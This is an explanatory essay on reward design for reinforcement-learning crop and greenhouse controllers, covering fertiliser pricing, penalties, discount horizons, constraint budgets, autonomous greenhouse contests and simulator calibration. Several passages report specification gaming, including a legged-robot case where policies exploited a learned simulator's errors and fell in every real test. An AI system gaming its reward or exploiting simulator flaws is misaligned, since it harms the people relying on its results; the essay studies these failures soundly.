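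Two details of this formula show how a reward can differ from what its designers meant. "Yield" is the weight of everything above ground, including stalks. And on any day when the controller fertilises, the printed formula defines the excess as the season's fertiliser total so far minus the threshold. The excess is negative until the total reaches the threshold, so subtracting it adds to the reward. Taken literally, the formula would reward the controller for fertilising early and often. The scores in the paper contain no such bonus, so the program presumably treats negative values as zero.

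### One weight and two fertiliser plans

Much of the same group then added irrigation in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), training maize policies under five sets of weights. The first set used approximate market prices of $0.158 per kg of maize, $0.79 per kg of nitrogen, and $1.10 per hectare for each litre of water per square metre. Another set doubled only the nitrogen price. The table compares the two resulting plans in the same simulated Florida season, with rounded dollar amounts per hectare.

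| | Plan A, trained at the market price | Plan B, trained at double the nitrogen price |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen, kg per hectare | 200 | 160 |
| Irrigation, litres per m² | 120 | 102 |
| Yield, kg per hectare | 10,852 | 10,358 |
| Maize revenue | $1,715 | $1,637 |
| Water cost | $132 | $112 |
| Profit with nitrogen at $0.79 | **$1,425** | $1,398 |
| Profit with nitrogen at $1.58 | $1,267 | **$1,272** |

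Plan A's extra 494 kg of maize is worth $78, and its extra water costs $20. That leaves $58 to pay for 40 kg more nitrogen, so plan A is more profitable as long as nitrogen costs less than about $1.46 per kg. Near that price the two plans' profits are almost equal, so a designer who watched only the score would see little sign that the best plan had changed.

Although doubling a weight did little damage here, setting it to zero did a lot. Tao and colleagues deliberately tested a case in which nitrogen was free. The resulting policy applied 19,920 kg of nitrogen per hectare, about 100 times as much as plan A and equivalent to the largest permitted daily dose on about 125 days. It produced 13 kg more maize than plan A, and 6,205 kg of nitrate leached from the field, compared with 36 kg under plan A.

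The surplus nitrogen added almost nothing to the controller's reward, so applying it was hardly a clever exploit. Nitrogen was free and the reward formula had no term for the harm, so nothing discouraged overuse. Free water had a similar but milder effect. The policy irrigated with 732 litres per m², six times as much as plan A, and produced 3.6% more maize.

The market price of nitrogen can partly substitute for a leaching charge. Plan A's reward included no charge for leaching, yet the plan leached 83% less than one based on a Florida growers' guide, which uses 360 kg of nitrogen. A fifth policy, trained with a heavy leaching charge, leached 39 kg, slightly more than plan A. It also scored slightly lower than plan A on the formula it was trained with, so its training had not found the best available policy. In that season the price of nitrogen was a good proxy for the harm it did. Anything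 that made fertiliser cheaper, such as a subsidy, would weaken the protection.

### Controllers that learn to do nothing

Charging for inputs can also stop a controller from learning. Fertiliser costs money immediately, but the maize it produces brings no reward until harvest, so a controller that has just begun to experiment mostly encounters the costs.

When Tao and colleagues gave their controller only the measurements a farmer could realistically make, every policy they trained learned to apply no nitrogen or water. They avoided this by training a second network to imitate the plan A controller, which had access to the simulator's hidden variables. The second network made $1,408 per hectare, almost as much as the plan A controller.

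The same thing happens with language models. *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to manage several simulated crops. When the reward subtracted the cost of inputs, the model often learned to do almost nothing if it answered without reasoning first, but learned to do much better if it reasoned. On a 19-year rotation of maize and soybeans scored on gross revenue, which ignores input costs, it did equally well with and without reasoning. In a single pair of runs with Llama-3.2-3B, the version without reasoning mostly did better, so reasoning may not solve the problem in general.

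A controller that does nothing scores badly, so learning to do nothing is a failure of training, not of specification. But it tempts designers to drop the charges from the reward, and a reward without charges doesn't penalise applying 20 tonnes of nitrogen per hectare.

### A reward for a tomato greenhouse

A greenhouse controller runs far more machinery than a fertiliser spreader. Van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma (2024), in *GreenLight-Gym*, adapted an existing tomato greenhouse simulator for training such controllers. The reward at each step is

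reward = value of fruit growth − cost of CO₂, heating and lamps − penalties

Growers add CO₂ because plants use it to grow. The penalties apply when the temperature is outside 15 to 34 °C, CO₂ is outside 300 to 1,600 parts per million, or relative humidity is outside 50 to 85%. Each penalty increases in proportion to the distance outside the limit.

Before adding profit and the penalties together, the program rescales each to run from 0 to 1, using penalty ranges that the designers set by hand. This rescaling weights the penalties against profit, so it determines how much profit the controller will give up to avoid one degree of excess heat.

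The reward formula needs penalties because the simulated tomatoes don't get sick. Van Laatum and colleagues warn that a reward based only on profit could be high in conditions that would harm a real crop, such as extreme humidity. *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (2026) raises the question of what a controller did to earn a high simulated return. That question and simulator errors each need their own section.

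### Free vents and screens

The tomato controller also moves the roof vents, a thermal screen that keeps heat in, and a blackout screen. The designers excluded the cost of operating this equipment from the reward because the motors use a negligible amount of electricity.

The motors may be cheap, but moving a vent or a screen has other costs. An open vent lets out heat and CO₂ that the grower has paid for, and the reward reflects that loss through later bills. A closed screen saves heat but can block light, and the reward reflects that loss only through reduced fruit growth. A controller that doesn't look far enough ahead will count the heat saved by closing the screen but not the lost fruit.

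This may have happened in van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues' *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (July 2026). One of its controllers used *model predictive control*, which searches at every step for the best sequence of actions over a short period, carries out the first action, and searches again. Here the period was one hour. Over 25 simulated spring days, the controller earned an average of €0.063 per m² per day from fruit, while a learned policy with the same prices and penalties earned €0.222.

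According to the study, the one-hour controller may have used the screens to save money and avoid penalties at the expense of growth. If so, this was specification gaming by an automatic search. But nobody tested the screens separately, and the search ran with loose settings that sometimes produced poor solutions. Repeating the trial with the screens fixed open would help settle the question. Charging the controller for running the screen motors wouldn't help, because its objective would still not account for the lost light.

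### How far ahead the reward reaches

The learned policy in that study accounted for rewards more than an hour away, but not nearly as far away as a harvest. The *discount factor*, γ, set this horizon by reducing a reward n steps away to γⁿ of its value. With γ = 0.995 and five-minute steps, a euro earned in an hour counts for 94 cents, one earned in a day for 24 cents, and one earned in a week for less than a hundredth of a cent.

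Engineers often summarise this as an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. Here the horizon is 200 steps, or roughly 16 hours, while a tomato takes 40 to 60 days to develop.

Short horizons are common in greenhouse research. Msaad, Harraway and McAllister (*RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control*, 2025) and Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) both trained controllers for simulated winter lettuce. The table shows effective horizons calculated from the published settings. The last row assumes that the controller acted at every five-minute step of the simulator.

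| Study | Crop | Step | γ | Effective horizon | Growing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overweg and colleagues | Wheat | 1 week | 1 | Whole season | One season |
| Tao and colleagues | Maize | 1 day | 0.99 | 100 days | About 160 days |
| Liu and colleagues | Lettuce | 30 minutes | 0.98 | 25 hours | 40 days |
| van Laatum and colleagues, 2026 | Tomato | 5 minutes | 0.995 | 17 hours | 40–60 days per fruit |
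| Msaad and colleagues | Lettuce | 30 minutes | 0.95 | 10 hours | 40 days |
| van Laatum and colleagues, 2024 | Tomato | 5 minutes | 0.9631 | 2¼ hours | 60 days simulated |

Without discounting, training can become unstable because total rewards over thousands of steps vary so much from run to run. But the discount factor is usually listed with the training settings, separately from the reward formula, even though it changes what the controller is trained to achieve.

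A lettuce grower's profit arrives on harvest day, so a learning algorithm rewarded only with that profit gets very little feedback for the first 39 days. Msaad and colleagues therefore rewarded each half-hour's growth, minus that half-hour's costs. These rewards add up to the harvest-day profit, apart from a constant for the seedlings' starting weight, but only if every step counts equally. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, growth at this time tomorrow counts for about 9% as much as growth now.

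Discounting in the maize reward reduces the value of a kilogram of maize harvested 100 days after fertilising to 37%, while the nitrogen is charged in full. In theory, this is like nearly tripling the nitrogen price, which would be more than enough to make plan B beat plan A. The controller still chose plan A's 200 kg, so the effect didn't appear in that run.

The 2024 tomato controllers learned to use the lamps very little, which Van Laatum and colleagues attribute to the high price of electricity. A two-hour horizon may also have contributed, since it ignores most of the later benefit of extra light. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

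How much this matters depends on the crop and the simulator. In the lettuce study, guidance from a learned policy helped controllers that planned an hour or two ahead, but made little difference to those that planned more than four hours ahead. The 2026 tomato study couldn't have detected harm that took weeks to appear, because each trial lasted a single day and the simulator counted sugar as yield once the plant sent it to the fruit, before the fruit developed.

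That study did find a way to make a controller that plans only one hour ahead account for later effects, with little extra computation. The learned policy predicted what state the greenhouse should be in after an hour, and the controller's plan had to end close to that state. At each step, the program used whichever of the two plans scored better. This combination earned the same fruit revenue as the learned policy while spending 27% less on heating and 12% less on lighting. Both methods were given perfect weather forecasts, which growers don't have.

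### When the season runs out

Every training run also has a last day, and the reward excludes anything that happens after it. A controller with access to the date can increase its reward by no longer spending on anything that would bring a return only after that day. Msaad and colleagues' controller has this access because it receives the number of the current step.

A controller rewarded for profit could save on heating by letting the temperature drop in the last week of the scored period. This is correct for lettuce that the grower cuts on day 40, since the plants have no later value. It would be a failure in a tomato house where the score covers 60 days but the vines keep bearing for months, because it could leave the grower with weakened plants.

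Documented cases of this are hard to find, and the greenhouse studies described here don't report one. They weren't designed to detect it, because their simulations stop when the scoring does. A researcher could test for it by running the simulator for another month and comparing the crop with one whose controller had trained on the longer period.

In the field, a reward for a single season similarly gives no value to nitrogen left in the soil for the next crop. The problem is harder to avoid with fruit trees, because a grower's actions in one year, even while the trees are dormant, affect later harvests. *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) therefore simulates pears and jujubes over several years. Counting more years also made the task harder to learn. Over three seasons of jujubes, none of the standard learning algorithms matched a simple fixed schedule of nitrogen and water.

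Another option is to keep the short training period and add the value of the living crop on the last day to the reward. Someone must then estimate what a half-grown vine is worth, but leaving the term out values the vine at zero.

### What a penalty lets a controller buy

Both lettuce studies penalize humidity above 80% at €0.0007 per m² for each percentage point in each half-hour. Heating costs €0.1281 per kWh, so the penalty for one excess point over a half-hour equals the cost of about 11 watts of heating per m² for the same time.

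Heating and ventilation can dry the air, but if lowering the humidity by one point takes more than 11 watts, the controller earns more by leaving the air damp and accepting the penalty. If energy prices double, the limit falls to about 5.5 watts and the greenhouse gets damper, although the lettuces tolerate mould no better than before.

The size of a penalty often has little to do with the harm it represents. In the 2026 tomato study, van Laatum and colleagues chose penalties large enough to discourage violations but of the same order of magnitude as the profit, so that they wouldn't dominate the reward. This scaling is sensible for training, but it isn't based on what disease would cost the grower.

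Liu and colleagues note that heavy penalties early in training can trap a controller in overcautious behaviour that sacrifices profit. Heavy penalties may also fail to prevent violations. Solow and colleagues trained a potato controller with a penalty of 10,000 points whenever rain or irrigation washed fertiliser off the field. Runoff still occurred on some days, even when the controller could observe both the day's rainfall and the fertiliser on the surface. One likely reason is that fertiliser can still be there when the next day's rain arrives, and a larger penalty doesn't help a controller avoid runoff it can't foresee.

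The same simulators also enforce some limits regardless of profit. In the lettuce greenhouse, the program reduces any heating command above 150 watts per m² to that figure. Engineers can't cap humidity or temperature this way, because these also depend on the weather. The simulated tomato greenhouse has no active cooling, so on hot, sunny days none of the controllers could bring the temperature down enough. A rule that allowed no violations would have been impossible to satisfy.

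### From a fixed price to a budget

A September 2026 study by Liu and colleagues replaces the fixed penalty with a budget. The grower sets how much violation to tolerate over the 40 days, and training adjusts the penalty to keep the controller within that limit.

At each half-hour step the controller earns a profit, r, and incurs a violation cost, c. The violation cost is a weighted sum of how far the greenhouse is outside its limits: 500 to 1,600 parts per million for CO₂, 10 to 20 °C for temperature, and at most 80% for humidity. The problem is to

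maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, J_r is its expected total profit, J_c is its expected total violation cost and d is the budget, here 0.7. Most learning algorithms maximise a single number, so the next step is to combine profit and violations in a *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of a violation. For any given λ, maximising L is the same as training on the reward r − λc, because λ × d doesn't depend on the policy. Training then alternates between improving the policy and correcting the price:

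1. Start with λ = 1.
2. Train the policy on r − λc for four simulated growing periods.
3. Measure the violation cost J_c without the multiplier.
4. Replace λ with λ + 0.01 × (J_c − 0.7), but never let it fall below a small minimum.
5. Return to step 2 with the new λ.

If the violation cost is 0.858, as it was for the controller with a fixed penalty, λ rises by 0.01 × 0.158, to about 1.0016, and violations are penalized slightly more. λ keeps rising until the policy meets the budget. If the violation cost falls below 0.7, λ falls too and the controller can pursue more profit. At λ = 2, it would be worth using 22 watts per m² to remove a point of humidity, instead of 11.

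The controller can still let the air get too damp at any moment if doing so raises its reward. The method limits only the total excess humidity, and only during training. λ is fixed afterwards, so a winter wetter than those in the training data could push the total over the limit.

The printed formula for J_c also contains the discount factor. Read literally, it would give a violation one week into the season about a thousandth of the weight of a violation on the first day, so the budget would cover little more than the first few days. The season totals in the results are so close to 0.7 that the program probably adds up violations without discounting.

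### What the budget cost the lettuce grower

Besides adding the budget, Liu and colleagues gave the controller the time of day and switched to a different kind of neural network, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection. The table shows the effects separately, with profit in euros per m² over 40 days.

| Controller | Profit | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 3.78 ± 0.15 | 0.858 ± 0.027 |
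| Budget only | 3.54 ± 0.06 | 0.695 ± 0.026 |
| Budget and new network | 3.64 ± 0.06 | 0.712 ± 0.039 |
| Budget and time of day | 3.76 ± 0.17 | 0.710 ± 0.025 |
| Budget, new network and time of day | 3.89 ± 0.15 | 0.698 ± 0.029 |

The full system reduced violations by 18.65% and raised profit by 2.91% (± 3.78 percentage points). Given that uncertainty, profit may not have risen. The budget alone reduced violations by about as much, 19.0%, but lowered profit by 6.3%, or €0.24 per m².

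That 6.3% is the best available estimate of what the budget costs. The other two changes made up the loss, but they could have helped the fixed-penalty controller too, since Liu and colleagues show that both improved training when there was no budget. The table does not include a fixed-penalty controller with both changes, which might well have earned more than €3.89.

Compared with the fixed penalty, the full system reduced humidity violations by 20.3%, CO₂ violations by 15.6% and temperature violations by 9.2%, so most of the violations remained. The method worked as specified, since its budget of 0.7 was 82% of what the fixed-penalty controller had used. It met the budget only on average. Its mean was 0.698 with a spread of 0.029, so some runs probably went over. Two of the partial versions exceeded the budget on average.

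The budget is itself a proxy for plant health. At the study's weights, a controller could use all of it by keeping humidity one point above the limit for 500 hours, or by keeping the air completely saturated for 25 hours. The formula counts these as equal, but they would probably affect a fungus that needs wet leaves differently. The simulation can't show the difference because it doesn't model disease.

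The general method allows several budgets, each with its own multiplier, although Liu and colleagues used only one. A grower worried about mould could set a separate budget for hours above 95% humidity, so that the controller couldn't offset a saturated night with better control of CO₂. Msaad and colleagues used a simpler safeguard when their greenhouse model was uncertain. They set the humidity limit in their planning controllers to 78%, two percentage points below the real limit of 80%.

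## When the simulator is wrong

Setting a lettuce controller's humidity limit two percentage points below the true limit leaves a margin for small errors in its model of the greenhouse, but not for effects the model leaves out. If simulated plants never get mouldy, damp air lowers the controller's score only if the designer remembered to add a penalty for it. The simulator is therefore part of the specification, because its equations determine the score as much as the reward formula does.

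Most of the cases below are weaknesses in simulators or gaps in hand-written scoring formulas. The one clear case of policies exploiting a simulator's errors comes from walking robots.

### Why engineers train on simulated crops

A lettuce crop takes about 40 days, so one greenhouse compartment gives a learning algorithm only about nine complete crops a year. GreenLight-Gym, the tomato simulator from van Laatum and colleagues, simulates more than 1,800 five-minute steps a second on one processor core. A million steps take under ten minutes in the simulator and nine and a half years in a greenhouse.

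Varied records from real greenhouses are also scarce. When Wageningen University & Research (WUR), in the Netherlands, held a contest to grow cucumbers with AI in 2018, the organisers had to generate artificial training data for the teams. The data came from two linked programs, KASPRO for the climate and INTKAM for the crop, as Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2019) explain in *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence*. Together, they assume that plants always have enough water and nutrients, and they leave out pests and diseases.

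Picking the policy with the highest simulated score tends to favour policies whose scores are overestimated, just as picking the highest measured saving tends to favour overestimated savings. A simulator can therefore be accurate for ordinary growing methods and still be badly wrong about the chosen policy.

Van Laatum and colleagues call their controllers' scores an upper limit, since the controllers had perfect measurements and complete weather information. The researchers also trained and tested them on the same spring, March and April 2010, so the scores don't show how the controllers would perform in another year.

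### Four contests in real greenhouses

The cucumber contest was the first of WUR's Autonomous Greenhouse Challenges, which are probably the best public test of such controllers on real crops. Each team remotely controls a 96 m² compartment, and another compartment serves as a reference.

| Trial | Crop | Teams with a higher net profit than the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cucumber | 1 of 5 |
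| 2019–20 | Cherry tomato | 5 of 5 |
| 2022 | Lettuce | 1 of 5 |
| 2024 | Dwarf tomato | 2 of 5, with a third about equal |

Experienced growers ran the reference in the first two trials, and the organisers' own algorithm ran it in the fourth. In 2018, net profit counted for 50% of the score, a jury's assessment of the algorithm for 30% and sustainability for 20%. Sonoma, the team with the largest harvest, had aimed to give its plants as much light as possible.

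Teams qualified for the second contest partly on simulated profit, as half of the points in the selection round came from a game of growing virtual tomatoes, according to WUR's *Winning teams for participation in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced*. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) reports that every team then made more money than the growers with a real crop over six months. The winner, AuTomatoes, earned the highest profit while using the fewest resources, according to Hoogendoorn's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*. So a controller trained with simulators can work on a real crop, though these teams also used expert rules and sent weekly pruning instructions to greenhouse staff.

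### Two hundred runs on a simulated lettuce crop

The third contest began with an online round in which 46 teams competed for the highest net profit from simulated lettuce. Liu, Choi and Liu (2025), in *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control*, describe how their team, AggieAI, came second. The round used four simulators, A to D, which differed in weather, greenhouse and lettuce variety. The ranking depended on simulator D, which was open for one hour and allowed each team 200 runs.

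AggieAI first trained neural networks to imitate the simulator so that a controller could practise without using up simulator runs. Because each prediction became the input for the next, errors accumulated, and forecasts were clearly worse at 20 steps than at one. The team dropped the idea because a growing cycle took about 1,000 steps.

The team turned instead to *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next settings to try. The team searched for the best values of about a dozen settings. Most stayed fixed for the whole crop, but a few, such as heating and CO₂, had separate values for day and night. This simple plan made a net profit of 8.00 on simulator D, compared with 8.68 for the leading team, Koala.

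The best settings differed a lot between the four simulators. The night heating temperature ranged from 3 to 10 °C, and the plan for simulator B used the lamps much more than the others did. Liu, Choi and Liu warn that settings tuned in simulation will probably be suboptimal in a real greenhouse.

AggieAI's search was guided only by the simulator's profit figure, so it was likely to turn up an exploit. The team reports none, but it also doesn't report growing any lettuce with its settings, so a plan that relied on a simulator error could have gone unnoticed. Koala is the only one of the top five teams in simulation whose name also appears among the five that grew real lettuce, so the contest can't show how well simulated rankings predict real ones.

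### Real lettuce

Petropoulou, van Marrewijk and colleagues (2023), in *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*, report the real rounds, in which teams grew one crop in late winter to adjust their algorithms and a second in early summer that decided the contest. A good head of at least 250 g earned €0.50, a slightly lighter one €0.40, and an underweight or deformed one nothing. The organisers multiplied the price by the average number of heads per m², then subtracted costs and €1 for each manual intervention.

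The table covers the second crop, in euros per m². The last column is income divided by density.

| Compartment | Heads per m² | Income | Operating costs | Intervention charges | Net profit | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 30.4 | 14.16 | 7.24 | 1.00 | 5.93 | €0.47 |
| Reference | 29.0 | 12.12 | 7.48 | none | 4.64 | €0.42 |
| DigitalCucumbers | 31.7 | 15.84 | 9.45 | 3.00 | 3.39 | €0.50 |
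| VeggieMight | 28.7 | 10.38 | 7.24 | 1.00 | 2.14 | €0.36 |
| CVA | 29.9 | 12.16 | 8.69 | 2.00 | 1.47 | €0.41 |
| MondayLettuce | 36.7 | 11.83 | 10.30 | 2.00 | −0.47 | €0.32 |

Koala won by using no lamps and very little CO₂, and by keeping the plants close together without ruining many of them. MondayLettuce packed its plants even more tightly and lost money. The score did account for crowding, at least when crowding made heads too small or misshapen to sell.

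The grading may have missed some of the damage. Petropoulou and colleagues write that the DigitalCucumbers team moved its plants apart so late that their roots had tangled and the crop suffered irreversible harm. Yet the team's income works out at the full price of €0.50 a head. Either the harm didn't affect the grades, or the published figures are inconsistent.

All five teams harvested the second crop five to nine days after it reached the target weight, although several had timed the first crop's harvest quite accurately. The weather had changed from late winter to early summer, so even practice on a real crop may not have prepared the algorithms for the next one.

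### How crowding won the fourth contest

The 2024 teams prepared with a version of KASPRO set up for the actual compartments, along with a model of the dwarf tomato. From mid-September, two weeks after planting, they could no longer change their algorithms. Maree, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato*, give the scoring formula, which simplifies to

net profit per m² per day = (gains per pot − costs per pot) × average pots per m² ÷ days

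The winning team, IDEAS, kept its plants crowded until late in the season. It earned €1.05 a pot, spent €0.44 and averaged 39.7 pots per m² over 70 days, for a profit of €0.34 per m² per day. The organisers' algorithm also earned €1.05 a pot, but it spent €0.67 and averaged 25.3 pots per m² over 74 days, for a profit of €0.13 per m² per day.

Crowding reduced the crop on each plant. IDEAS harvested 219 g of ripe fruit per pot, the least of any team. But the price stopped rising at 150 g, so the smaller crop did not lower the price IDEAS received.

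In several compartments, crowding also turned lower leaves yellow and made stems so thin that the plants were unstable and hard to move. Maree and colleagues say these problems mattered little in the contest because they weren't part of the objective, but that a commercial grower might need to consider them. Buyers value these potted plants for their looks, but the organisers couldn't measure looks reliably, so they used ripe-fruit weight as a proxy.

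In this case, people wrote a formula that left out a term. The omission isn't clearly a failure, because a grower who wants only the fruit might be delighted with IDEAS's method, which produced the equivalent of 45 kg per m² a year, compared with about 30 kg for typical commercial cherry tomato growing. The teams kept their algorithms secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a person or a program came up with the strategy.

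Every team's algorithm also lost profit by harvesting at least five days too late. IDEAS could have earned about 17% more by harvesting earlier. The late harvests were due to caution or error rather than gaming, because harvesting early carried a heavier penalty than harvesting late and the camera couldn't see the lower fruit well.

Other problems came from parts of a greenhouse that a climate model doesn't cover. Team Trigger based its watering on the weight of some pots on a scale. When the spacing changed, the algorithm mishandled the number of pots on the scale and stopped watering, so the team had to step in. Team Tomatonuts harvested about ten days early because it feared damage from whiteflies, which its algorithm had no data on. HortiDaily's *WUR announces winners of Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* reports that the team also acknowledged a significant difference between simulated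 and real greenhouses.

### A documented exploit in walking robots

No one seems to have published a case of a greenhouse controller exploiting a flaw in its simulator. The contests weren't designed to find one, since nobody compared each policy's simulated profit with its real profit under the same weather and prices.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes how researchers rebuilt a simulator for a four-legged robot by training networks on 10,000 rows of recorded walking. The simulator predicted new recordings accurately, but none of the training rows contained a fall, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from.

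The researchers then trained walking policies inside the rebuilt simulators. In the single-network versions, at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall. When the same policies were tested in physics, the robot fell in all 80 episodes. The learning algorithm had gamed the specification by producing policies that moved into situations where the simulator was wrong in their favour. These situations were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those reached by a working policy.

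A greenhouse simulator trained on records from well-run greenhouses could have the same gap, because those records include few examples of dying crops. KASPRO and GreenLight are less prone to this problem because their equations come from physics and plant science, but those equations can also be wrong.

### Splitting a reward into named parts

A controller might earn a high simulated profit by growing more fruit, by finding a shortcut with the screens, or through lucky weather. *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*, published in July 2026 by Bie, Xu and Wang of China Agricultural University, proposes a way to check which of these happened before anyone installs the controller.

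The method starts with GreenLight-Gym's usual reward of profit minus penalties, and changes it to

reward = 0.7 × usual reward + 0.3 × sum of seven named parts

The parts cover temperature comfort, heating and venting in the right direction, CO₂ dosing, humidity, lamps, screens and overall use of equipment. Temperature comfort, for example, is

0.1 × max(0, 1 − |temperature − target| / 5)

This gives 0.1 at the target temperature and 0 when the temperature is 5 °C or more away from it. CO₂ dosing earns points only when there is reasonable daylight, the vents are mostly closed and the concentration is below 800 parts per million (ppm). Dosing at night or with the vents wide open loses points.

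An engineer can then see which parts a policy scored on. The parts are also proxies, with formulas and weights that people chose, so a policy could game them.

Training still worked with the new reward. Across three runs each, tomato policies trained with the named parts averaged 169.5 on the usual reward, and those trained without them averaged 168.8. All of them beat a standard rule-based controller. The learned policy could adjust that controller's commands only slightly, which probably left little room for a drastic exploit.

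### Recalibrating the simulator on real logs

Bie and colleagues then adjusted the simulator to match logs from the 2019–20 cherry tomato contest:

1. Feed the simulator the recorded weather and the commands that a team really gave.
2. Compare the simulated temperature, humidity and CO₂ with the measurements.
3. Try 24 sets of values for 12 parameters, such as air leakage and boiler capacity, scoring each on the first half of a three-day period.
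4. Check the result on the second half, and reject any set that makes the temperature error more than 1 °C worse.

The score for each set is the sum of its temperature error divided by 5 °C, its humidity error divided by 20 percentage points and its CO₂ error divided by 500 ppm. A temperature error of 1 °C therefore counts the same as a CO₂ error of 100 ppm.

The table shows how much the chosen set reduced the error in each log. A minus sign means that the error grew.

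| Log | CO₂, ppm | Humidity, percentage points | Temperature, °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatoes | 1,759 | 6.4 | −0.83 |
| AiCU | 113 | 4.2 | −0.03 |
| Reference growers | 91 | 4.3 | 0.84 |
| Digilog | 63 | 2.2 | 0.65 |
| Published average | 563 | 4.3 | 0.18 |

The published average reduction of 563 ppm comes mostly from one team's greenhouse. The other three logs average 89 ppm. The published figure also counts three of the four logs twice, because two ways of preparing the data gave identical results. Counting each log once gives averages of 506 ppm and 0.16 °C.

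Temperature clearly improved in two cases and clearly got worse in one, which the small average doesn't show. According to the abstract, temperature didn't get worse in any case, but that is true only in the sense that no log crossed the 1 °C limit.

### What a score in the default simulator is worth

Calibration reduced the default simulator's CO₂ error on the Automatoes log by 1,759 ppm, so the original error was at least that large. That exceeds the width of the 300 to 1,600 ppm range in which GreenLight-Gym's usual reward applies no CO₂ penalty. With an error that size, the simulator could penalise a policy when the real CO₂ level was acceptable, or reward CO₂ dosing based on a concentration that the real greenhouse never had.

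The average score also fell, from 168.8 for policies trained with the usual reward in the default simulator to 89.5 for new policies trained in the recalibrated one. Bie and colleagues don't draw this comparison, but it suggests that nearly half of the default score depended on assumptions that didn't fit the contest greenhouse.

A drop in earnings after recalibration isn't evidence that the first policies were exploiting the simulator's errors. Recalibration changed the simulated equipment, including the boiler and the CO₂ supply, and a greenhouse with weaker equipment may earn less. A better test would be to run a policy trained in the default simulator, unchanged, in the recalibrated one. If it did much worse than the rule-based controller there, its original score probably relied on the default simulator's errors.

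The recalibrated simulator isn't a faithful copy of the greenhouse either. Its floor area came out at 15 m², although the real compartments measured 96 m². Three other parameters ended at the edge of their search range. Bie and colleagues say the values shouldn't be read as estimates of the real equipment. The values may fit the logs only because their errors cancel out, and the errors could stop cancelling under a new policy that uses the equipment differently.

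The named parts in the simulator and the logs also can't be compared directly, because the simulator adds up 96 scores a day while the logs record one. This mismatch alone made the temperature comfort scores look about five points apart, and correcting it reduced the gap to 0.1 or less. After recalibration, the simulated parts were about 17% closer to the logged ones on average, but only 62 of 112 individual comparisons improved.

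### Approximating a policy with simple rules

The last step approximates the policy's commands for each piece of equipment with a *decision tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions about conditions such as humidity or sunlight. R² measures how well the tree reproduces the commands, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Equipment | R² with the usual reward | R² with the named parts |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal screen | 0.652 | 0.835 |
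| Lamps | 0.631 | 0.838 |
| Blackout screen | 0.592 | 0.750 |

In the default simulator, policies trained with the named reward parts were easier to summarise. In the recalibrated simulator, the average across all six controls was about 0.94 with either reward, so the choice of simulator mattered more than the choice of reward there. The policies are probably simple partly because they only adjust the commands of a rule-based controller.

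A policy can follow simple rules, such as "keep the screen closed", and still be bad, but a grower can read those rules and object. In this study, wind speed was the most important input for the lamps under both rewards. A grower would expect sunlight to matter most, so this is worth investigating before anyone connects the policy to real lamps. The cause may be a harmless coincidence of wind and cloud in the simulated weather.

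Bie and colleagues present the audit as a check before deployment and don't claim that it improves yields. They also scored the contest logs with the named parts to see whether teams with higher scores had grown more. For the six cucumber compartments of 2018, the rank correlation was 0.829, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only six compartments, 5.8% of random orderings would give a correlation at least that strong in either direction (p = 0.058). The correlation was 0.200 for the cherry tomatoes and 0.029 for the dwarf tomatoes, so the results give little evidence that the named parts measure good growing in general.

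### Discarding the best-looking samples

Another approach tries to make training less dependent on the simulator's accuracy. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Greenhouse Control*, trained several neural networks on different subsets of greenhouse data and used them together as a tomato simulator. Before each policy update, their *sample dropout* method ranks the simulated steps by reward and discards the top 20%. The policy learns from the rest, so training concentrates on less favorable conditions.

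Zhang and colleagues tested the policies in a separate commercial simulator. When the air was between −2 and 10 °C, the crop reached 73% of its normal fresh weight with sample dropout and 63% without it. Sample dropout also improved results in extreme heat, in very humid air and without sunlight. In normal conditions it left profit about the same, but discarding more than 20% of the samples clearly reduced profit.

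This is good evidence that the method makes a policy more robust, at least in simulation, but much weaker evidence that it protects against simulator errors. The method selects samples by reward without checking their accuracy, and a step may score highly because the simulator is wrong or because the weather was sunny. The method also discards the highest-reward samples from the real greenhouse, which contain no simulator error.

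Suppose a simulator does not model mould and therefore overstates the reward on 50 humid days out of 100. Discarding the 20 highest-scoring days leaves at least 30 overstated days in the training data. If those 20 are all sunny, dry days, all 50 overstated days remain.

Other parts of the same system address the cause more directly, by continually retraining the networks on new greenhouse data and blocking implausible simulated conditions such as extreme temperatures. An engineer could also discard simulated steps on which the networks' predictions differ, since this often means that they have too little data. But networks trained on records without mould will probably all predict no harm from humid air. For the controller to learn to avoid humid air, someone has to add mould to the simulator or penalise the humidity that causes it.

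## Cells, livestock and weeds that respond to selection

Living things on a farm or in a laboratory may change from one year to the next, whereas an engineer who recalibrates a greenhouse simulator can expect the boiler to work as before. Individual cells, hens and weeds vary, and their offspring inherit some of the differences. If a measure determines which of them survive or breed, the traits that helped them score well will become more common in the next generation, whether or not the operator wanted those traits.

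Selection optimises without a learning algorithm. Even if a weed sprayer's software never changes, the weeds it misses leave more seed than the weeds it kills.

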